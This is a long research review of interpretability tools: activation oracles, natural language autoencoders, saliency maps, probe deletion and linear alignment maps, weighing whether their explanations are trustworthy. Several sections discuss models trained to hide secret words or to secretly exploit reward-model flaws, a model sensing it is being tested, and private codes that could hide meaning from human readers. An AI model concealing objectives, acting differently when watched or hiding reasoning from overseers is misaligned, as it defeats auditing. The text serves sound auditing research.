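Nine questions are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but they plainly didn't help. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it contains knowledge of these events, and its fine-tuning seems to have undone some of the censorship. Someone who had seen only the first column would probably have concluded that the oracle had extracted hidden knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version for the ICML 2026 conference, recommends that researchers run the oracle without activations as a standard check.

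This check and the text-only baseline catch different mistakes. Running the verbaliser without activations shows what it can produce from its own knowledge and the wording of the question. This can't detect text inversion, because the verbaliser needs the activations to reconstruct the text. A verbaliser's score is evidence of privileged information only if it beats both baselines.

On tasks closer to their training, the oracles did beat a language model that saw the same few words. They were better at predicting the next token in the target model's reasoning (F1 of 0.38 against 0.30) and much better at recovering the previous one (0.45 against 0.20). When the target model was about to reconsider a step, the oracle picked the right reason out of four in 66% of cases, against 47% for the language model, though there were only 15 questions. When researchers nudged the activations slightly in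 a "pirate" direction, the oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea, even though another language model still judged the target model's text to be normal.

The oracle did worse at explaining in its own words why the model was about to reconsider. After Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% of the oracle's explanations were both specific and correct. In 15 cases where the oracle had succeeded, they edited the model's earlier reasoning to change the reason for reconsidering, but kept the words at the probed position the same. The oracle's answer changed to match the new reason in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

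### Better training and repeated sampling

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, responded to these criticisms by changing the training. They thought LatentQA encouraged vagueness and guessing, because many of its answers can't easily be recovered from the activations. For their dataset, a language model split the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but one that might be answerable from the activations. This makes text inversion less rewarding during training, but it depends on a language model's judgement of what the activations are likely to contain.

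Bauer and colleagues also trained on text written by the target model, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, and inserted them more strongly. Together the changes raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but they call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate often. Oracles trained for particular tasks never consistently outperformed a linear probe.

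They reply in part that the earlier tests underestimated the original oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a task about flattering answers, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, so this tendency can't fully explain their poor result unless they calculated the AUC from the oracle's written answers alone. The original oracle also did better with more input. When asked why a model was about to reconsider, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was better than that of an ordinary Qwen model that read the whole text.

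Bauer and colleagues also filtered out bad answers by asking the oracle for a Taboo word ten times and keeping its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% on the answers they kept, but they kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Repeated sampling is more useful than asking the oracle how sure it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the signs of uncertainty in its own activations.

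But agreement between samples shows only that an oracle is consistent. An oracle that answered "10" to every arithmetic problem would be perfectly consistent. The filter probably works for Taboo because the oracle has no default secret word to give when the activations don't help. For Ahmed Hassan, it would have a default answer, and all ten samples might be "Egypt".

### Secrets that only the target model knows

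The strongest evidence that oracles can report privileged information comes from a later Taboo experiment. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen named the word correctly 94% of the time for models that were trained only on the game and readily gave hints.

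Without activations, an oracle could average at most 20% over the five words. Text inversion can't explain the result either. The activations came from five kinds of situation, and in some of them the target model's text contained no clue, for instance because the model was responding to an unrelated request. The oracle averaged 94% over the five situations, so it was right at least 70% of the time in the worst of them.

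The two kinds of secret are very different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the results for invented people. In Taboo, fine-tuning concentrates on a single word, which leaves a trace in the target model's activations even when the conversation is about something else. Facts about a hundred invented people probably leave no such trace, and the model may retrieve each one only when someone asks for it. Jakkli and colleagues suspected something similar about the original auditing results. They point to research suggesting that this kind of fine-tuning acts like a constant push on the activations in one direction, and oracles are good at detecting such pushes. There is much weaker evidence that oracles can read what an ordinary model is processing.

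Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle's accuracy at reading a secret fell to 35% if it had trained on activations from a model with that secret. They had expected it to rise. Oracles that had trained on a model with a different secret scored 71%. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle that had trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle that had trained on "moon" did the opposite.

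A linear probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's activations at a late layer, even when the oracle didn't name it. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers made the right word more likely again. The oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in every activation during training but was almost never part of the right answer.

An auditor who asked this oracle about a suspicious model would get a confident wrong answer. Tests with known secrets were enough to reveal the problem, as the output-only view would predict. But Bersia and Gaintseva had to look inside the oracle, using simple tools, to find out that it had the word and failed to report it. Training the oracle on data like the data it would be used for, as is usually advised, would have made it worse.

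Researchers already use oracles for questions with no known answer to check against. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), researchers trained an oracle with the original recipe and asked it whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, and asked the question with the options in both orders to account for an oracle's tendency to favour the option it read last. Text inversion remains a problem, because an oracle can reconstruct enough of a test-like prompt to recognise it as a test and answer "evaluation" whether or not the target model had noticed.

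## If a description lets us rebuild the activation, is the description true?

To train an activation oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, which they lack for most of what a model represents. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic described a kind of verbaliser that can learn without such answers, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the words alone. Each description is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so it can be scored even if nobody knows what the activation contains. A high score shows that the second model can rebuild the activation accurately from the description, but does not by itself show that the description is true.

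### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target model. The target model itself stays fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model processes a text, and researchers record an activation *h* at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through. They scale *h* to length 1.
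2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with *h* in place of one of the words. It writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the same layer, reads *z* and returns a list of numbers, *R*(*z*).
4. Training adjusts both models to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*.

The quantity they minimise is the average squared distance

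*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

and they report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned *h̄* would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

Suppose activations had only two entries, one that depends on the language of the text and one that depends on its subject:

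| Text | *h* | Description | *R*(*z*) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, trains to Lyon | (0.8, 0.6) | "French, trains to Marseille" | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 |
| French, recipe for soup | (0.8, −0.6) | "French, recipe for cake" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |
| English, trains to Leeds | (−0.8, 0.6) | "English" | (−0.8, 0.0) | 0.36 |
| English, recipe for bread | (−0.8, −0.6) | "A recipe" | (0.0, −0.6) | 0.64 |

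The four activations average to (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from that average. The mean error is 0.26, so the FVE is 1 − 0.26/1 = 0.74. The two descriptions with a false detail have the smallest errors, while the two that are entirely true have the largest because they leave something out. A real activation has thousands of entries, and some of them may well distinguish Lyon from Marseille. Naming the wrong city would then increase the error, by an amount that depends on how far the wrong word moved the reconstruction.

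Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of texts, and trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. (For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.)

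Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require *z* to be readable, or its meaning to be related to *h*. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The summaries, together with a penalty for drifting from their style, keep the descriptions in English. Even so, the writing got steadily worse during training.

### Editing a description to change the model

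Most of the evidence that the descriptions are about the model comes from checks that don't use the reconstruction score. One of them involves a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the line break, before the second line begins, already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference:

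Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original)

*h* ← *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push the model stopped using "rabbit". The change of rhyme worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the state at the line break affects the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. A good enough reconstructor would produce a vector that steers the model from "rabbit" to "mouse" even if the verbaliser's "rabbit" had no basis in the original activation. The better reasons to believe the description are that the model goes on to write "rabbit", and that earlier research using other methods had found the same kind of planning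 in Claude Haiku 3.5.

In a second experiment, the edited description did not name the outcome. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gives an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and pushed the activation accordingly, odd numbers became much more common. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the push works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. A belief, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to that in the same way. The behaviour is also fragile, and apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's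 public interface.

### A fault traced to training data

The language-switching case is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned any other.

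This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply accidentally left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. Neither the verbaliser nor the reconstructor could have influenced that data, so the search was a real test of the hypothesis. The examples confirm the general theme of the descriptions, but not every claim in them.

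### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Developers worry that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Sometimes Claude writes that it suspects one, but it could also suspect one without writing so. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random points in each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 indicated that Claude suspected a test. Nobody can observe what Claude actually believed, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief:

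| Change | Effect on measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests instead of ordinary use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, 7 of which had no written suspicion at all; 4% on ordinary coding sessions |
| Pushing activations towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to look more like real use | Lower or unchanged on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

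Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports measured awareness of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations.

The researchers acknowledge that the percentages mean little. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the chance of at least one such mistake among 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. On a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude wrote down its suspicions. Descriptions of activations right next to the written suspicion didn't mention the suspicion.

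Šekrst and Geld accept that the verbaliser detects some difference between tests and real use, but they don't think this shows a belief. An activation that represented only benchmark formatting, or how artificial a prompt looks, would pass the same checks. As with oracles, text inversion could also be the cause, although it can't easily explain the steering result, because the prompts were the same with and without steering. But the steering came from comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't, so the result shows that a verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when researchers have put it there.

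### Auditing a misaligned model

The audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing an Oxford study. An AI agent questioned the model and won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

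That is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the verbaliser from the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. The verbaliser might have repeated this without finding it in the activations. This would hardly matter to an auditor, because the knowledge belongs to the target model either way, but it does matter if we want to know whether a description is true of *h*. One result suggests that the activations did contribute. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not reward models in general, and a verbaliser that only repeated what was in its weights would probably have mentioned reward models in general at either layer.

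### False details that still help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the verbaliser's claims against the texts. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

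The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the verbaliser's descriptions became much more useful for reconstructing the activation. This is the paper's most direct evidence against treating the FVE as a measure of truth.

The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, so the reconstructor can distinguish them to some extent. But the results were noisy, and the researchers call the test only a weak check on any single claim. Removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think we should expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the right region. True claims would then score well because they are usually the closest. On their view, a false claim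 like "trains to Marseille" helps for the same reason when the train is going to Lyon.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in a public NLA's descriptions with false ones. He detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims, though the method probably missed some effects.

Anthropic's researchers read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions, which they found were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so a verbaliser that fills gaps with a standard guess could repeat that guess at each of them.

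### Hidden codes

So far the words have at least had their ordinary meanings. But the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, and they could settle on a private code in which "rabbit" means something else. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let σ be any rule that swaps descriptions for other descriptions and that someone can reverse. Make the verbaliser write σ(*z*) instead of *z*, and make the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads. Then

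*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = *R*(*z*)

so every reconstruction is exactly what it was before, and so is the FVE. If σ exchanges "French" and "Turkish", a person who reads the description of the Lyon sentence will now think it is in Turkish. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs use codes like this, only that a high FVE is no evidence against one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. If the information were in the choice of words or the order of the passages, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the passages or translating them into French should destroy it. All three caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Cutting each description to two or three sentences caused a large drop, but shortening also removes information that anyone could read.

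These tests are good at detecting codes in a description's wording but less good at detecting codes in its meaning. If "Turkish" stood for French, a paraphrase would still call the text Turkish, a French translation would call it *turc*, and a reconstructor that can process both English and French could still decode either one. A person can catch this swap by reading the original text, but reading the text doesn't verify a claim about what the model is planning.

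Denamganaï ran a similar paraphrase test on the public NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. When an outside model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation, compared with 15% when the words were scrambled. But 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25%, and reading the rewordings didn't reveal which ones did.

Another way to look for a private code is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the model that wrote them. Denamganaï gave descriptions from Qwen's NLA to the reconstructor from Gemma's, and compared how well each reconstructor could use them to recognise a true account of the conversation. Gemma's did about as well as Qwen's own. On descriptions from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts appeared in their original wording. So at least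 one of the two NLAs seems to have some conventions that a reconstructor trained separately misses. In Dingeto's experiments on synthetic data, where the truth was known exactly, jointly trained pairs developed private codes in every standard run.

### Recognising a conversation and knowing what is true of it

Denamganaï's main experiment tests more directly what a reader can learn from a description. For each of 96 real conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of things such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two claims. Another language model, the judge, read the NLA's description and picked the account it supported. In an easier version of the task, the rivals were true accounts of other conversations.

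The judge can spot some rivals without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran it with the description of a different conversation to get a floor score. The reported gain is the fraction of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the judge covers when given the conversation's own description. Garg used the same calculation for probes.

On the harder task, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

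| What the judge read | Gain at recognising the conversation | Gain at recognising the true account |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 95% | 99.7% |
| The description by Qwen's NLA | 73% | 12% |

The gain on the harder task was 26% with Gemma's NLA. A reader can generally use the descriptions to tell which conversation they belong to, but they don't help much in deciding what is true of that conversation.

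The verbaliser may be only partly at fault. A linear probe on the same activations had a gain of only 17% on the harder task, so many of the details may not have been accessible in the activation. In that case, a reliable verbaliser would still have left them out.

Šekrst and Geld give the philosophical version of this result. A description must pick out a state to let us rebuild it, but it need not be correct about what the state does. They compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first would help explain how a model got from Dallas to the state capital, Austin. A false description can also pick something out. Identifying one activation among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, which a few distinctive words can supply whether or not they are accurate. Denamganaï notes that in a closely related, independently developed design,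 descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbaliser did.

Denamganaï also reports an experiment in which researchers began training one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with normal summaries and another with deliberately false ones. Their final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. Training on the reconstruction error lowered the share of claims that a language model judged plausible from 21% to 7.6% for the first NLA, and raised it from 0.08% to 0.7% for the second. Any truth in the descriptions seems to have come mainly from the summaries, and reconstruction did little to add or preserve it. This was one small model, and the percentages for larger ones may be much better, but the near-equal FVEs are hard to reconcile with the idea that true descriptions reconstruct best.

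Other independent studies have found mixed results. Audrey Anurin found that descriptions from public NLAs mostly summarise the input and contain many invented quotations. Camila Blank and others tested whether verbalisers' descriptions can reveal a model's intermediate steps, such as "iron" when the model is asked for the chemical symbol for element 26. The NLA descriptions included many of these steps, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the context contradicted.

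### One activation and no leading question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser is a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the verbaliser could add conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. They consider this less likely with sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which do much simpler arithmetic.

They have two replies. They speculate that the verbaliser has less opportunity to make its own inferences because it sees a single activation rather than the whole text. It also gets no leading question. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, but an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint.

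The first reply seems weak. A single activation limits the verbaliser's evidence, but the verbaliser can still decode "Lyon" and infer the rest. Having less evidence may even lead to more guessing, because the prompt requires four or five passages however little *h* contains. The invented quotations are what we would expect if the verbaliser decoded only the gist of the text and had to fill in the rest.

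The second reply is better, and the language-switching case supports it, since nobody would have thought to ask about Russian. But the earlier prompt for the summaries told Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about a model's thoughts, and the verbaliser learned to write the same way.

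A verbaliser that isn't given a question may also leave out relevant information. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, and only a run without the hint shows which is which. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could distinguish them with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on general-knowledge questions. None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint.

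The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on this distinction and Denamganaï chose the position where it worked best for Qwen. But the activations did contain the information, and the NLA's descriptions were about the question and its topic instead. So if an NLA's description doesn't mention a motive, that is very little evidence that the model has none.

The best evidence that an NLA can report information its verbaliser didn't already contain comes from models fine-tuned to hide a word in the game of Taboo. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model, and had an NLA describe it. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on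 models kept out of that training. An NLA made for the original model could get the word only from the activations. As with oracles, though, a single word fine-tuned into a model is probably much easier to read than an ordinary passing thought.

### A checker that trained with the writer

The arithmetic of the reconstruction score is as transparent as a linear probe's. Anyone can subtract one list of numbers from another, square the differences and add them up. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the text carried enough information for the reconstructor to recover most of the variation between activations. It doesn't show that the information was in what the text means to a person, because the reconstructor is a neural network.

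Opaque checkers are not always a problem. The simulator that scores a neuron's label is also a language model, but it wasn't trained with the model that wrote the label, and its predictions have to match activity which that model doesn't control. The two halves of an NLA adjust to each other throughout training, so their agreement is weaker evidence, just as a match between Skaer's two microscopes would have proved much less if someone had spent days tuning them until their pictures matched.

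One remedy is a reconstructor that has never seen the verbaliser's output. It would expose many private codes, and it wouldn't have to be transparent to do so. There is still some way to go, since existing reconstructors may not read outside text well. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried using one to score ordinary labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the scores were almost always very bad. (They suspect a flaw in their method, because a feature's direction is not the same kind of thing as a full activation.)

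However, an independent checker would not make the descriptions true. It would still reward "trains to Marseille" for producing an activation close to the right one, and so would a reconstructor simple enough for a person to follow. Hidden codes come from training the writer and the checker together, but false details survive because rebuilding an activation doesn't test whether the description's claims about it are true.

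Claims therefore need checking against something other than the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this, treating descriptions as hypotheses and looking for confirmation in training data, interventions or other tools. Šekrst and Geld agree with the advice but object that it works well mainly where there is little need for it. A language switch leaves evidence in the training data, and a wrong quotation is easy to find by rereading the text. But researchers know a model's hidden objective only when they have planted it themselves, and nobody has done that in the models people use.

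## Do tools simple enough to understand give trustworthy explanations?

For years, researchers have used tools whose calculations a person could do by hand with enough time. They have often drawn wrong conclusions from these tools, even though they knew every step of the calculation. This is a problem for the transparent-tool view, which recommends going back to such tools when a verbaliser's claims are hard to check.

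### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *S* is the classifier's score for, say, "bird" and *x* is the image. The gradient measures how much the score would change if someone altered each pixel slightly. These maps are noisy, so researchers have proposed many variants. Guided backpropagation, from 2014, makes the pictures look much better with one change, which is to replace negative gradients with zero wherever the calculation passes back through a ReLU.

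In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a standard image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output, until nothing learned was left. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the gradient map changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map still showed the bird, even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

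"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if its shape had led to the answer. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced very similar pictures.

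Adebayo and colleagues could partly explain the resemblance. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter *w*, the gradient at a pixel is

∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ *w*ₖₗ

where each *a* is 1 if the filter's output at that neighbouring position is positive and 0 if it isn't. In a uniform patch of sky all the *a*'s are the same, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. The outline of the bird therefore appears whatever the filter is. They only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

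Later work has made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks without this problem, such as classifying pairs of photographs in which an espresso determines the label and the baboon next to it is irrelevant. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both objects for a random network. So the method responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

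The test can also pass a bad method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A faithful map should also keep some similarity after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the upper layers cannot make the output depend on the grass, so a good map will leave it blank before and after. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images to see which ones affected the prediction, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient methods that had passed the randomisation test.

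Researchers still run the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but it is too crude to rank them. Everyone in this dispute knew exactly how guided backpropagation works, but they disagreed about what its pictures mean. That meaning depends on the image and the network as well as on the method's rule.

### Deleting what a probe has found

Because a linear probe can read a property that the target model never uses, researchers also try removing the information to see whether the model gets worse. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

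*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

is the same activation with nothing left along *w*. Researchers often make this change while the model is running and measure its accuracy. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a more thorough version called amnesic probing. They delete the probe's direction, train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They look at the model's behaviour only after this process is complete.

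*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why deleting only one direction isn't enough. Suppose an activation stores the same bit twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry without any loss. The model's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy and doesn't change if it relies on the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

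This happened in small networks of five types that Jiang trained on simple tasks. One task was parity, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Another was to output how deeply nested a bracket is. After one deletion, a new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

Deleting one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and a related task about reordering three objects. The networks must use parity, because it is the answer they give, but such a small drop would usually be taken to mean that they hardly used it. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, nine of the ten combinations of network and task lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. In an ordinary language model,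 nobody would have known in advance that the usual conclusion from the first result was wrong.

The opposite mistake is also possible. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe on the altered activations was still right every time. The information was still in the activations, but the network was sensitive to the form that had been deleted.

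In one run on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, about chance, but the network performed as well as before. Either the network didn't need the parity at that layer, or the parity survived in a form that no linear probe can read. Jiang acknowledges that the method cannot rule out the second possibility.

The thorough version is also hard to complete in larger models. In two pretrained language models with 130 and 160 million parameters, Jiang deleted up to 256 directions, and a probe could still do better than chance in 12 of 16 cases. Even the small networks had this problem on the bracket task, where Jiang deleted 100 of their 128 dimensions. Deleting 100 random dimensions was enough to do a lot of damage.

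### Gender that seems to control a verb

The theorem that a flexible enough alignment map can match any algorithm to any network concerns nonlinear maps. *Parasite Features*, by some of the same researchers, shows that linear maps can also produce a false match, so allowing only linear maps is not enough to prevent one.

In English, the verb agrees with the subject's number, not its gender. A competent model writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Suppose someone adds a neuron to this model that is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if the subject is a woman. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, it can't affect what the model writes.

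Call the neuron's value *g*, and suppose the same layer holds a number *n* that does matter, with "is" following when *n* is below zero and "are" when it is above. Now take the linear map

φ(*g*, *n*) = (*g*, *n* − *g*)

which anyone can undo by adding the first entry back to the second. To test the rule "men take singular verbs, women take plural ones", a researcher copies the first entry from one sentence to the other:

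| | (*g*, *n*) | φ(*g*, *n*) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | is |
| Base with the first entry from the source | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | are |

The swap makes the verb plural, as the rule predicts. In the other direction, copying the man's entry into the woman's sentence gives *n* = −3 and the verb "is", which also fits the rule. Gender appears to control the verb, but the connection between them is in the map, not in the model.

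With any linear map, swapping one entry changes the activation like this:

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*r*·(*h*_source − *h*_base)) *w*

where *r* is the direction in which the map measures a difference between the two inputs and *w* is the direction in which it adds that difference back. In the example *r* is (1, 0), which is pure gender, and *w* is (1, 1), which is gender and number together. A rotation always has *r* = *w*, so it has less freedom. The best it can do here is to raise *n* from −1 to exactly 0, which is the borderline. But if the neuron held ±2 instead of ±1, a rotation would work as well.

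The general theorem in *Parasite Features* requires one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that controls the output. If the two are perpendicular, the map can add the difference along the first to the second with some strength λ. The strength has to be large enough for a swap between groups to change the output, and small enough for a swap within a group to leave it alone:

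*M*/*D* < λ < *m*/*s*

Along the first direction, *D* is the smallest distance between the groups and *s* is the largest distance within a group. Along the second, *M* is the farthest any activation has to move to guarantee that the output changes, and *m* is the shortest move that could change it by accident. If the groups are compact and far apart, such a λ exists. The theorem doesn't require the model to connect the two directions in any way.

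Real models have no added neuron, but they often represent a subject's gender somewhere. The researchers used maps that rotate an activation and then apply a linear function to two entries of the result. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, another made a sentence's topic control the sentiment the model assigned it. Copying an entry from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert pushed the model towards "negative", although both sentences were full of praise. On average, swapping entries between topics made the intended word 37 times more likely relative to the other word.

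Nobody would propose these rules seriously, and the model's own answers refute them, because without a swap it writes "is" after both subjects. Addition is a harder case. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a one carries into the tens. A public benchmark suggests that Llama might have an internal variable for this carry. Rotations hadn't found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps did. Copying the entry from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, changes the answer from 91 to 81. Llama gets over 99% of such sums right, so its own answers fit the proposal.

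The researchers think that this variable is spurious too. With the same type of map, they could make the carry shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, even though carrying a one never adds, for example, 7 to a sum. At least 96.6% of the swaps worked. A high score is therefore no evidence for the original result, though that result could still be true.

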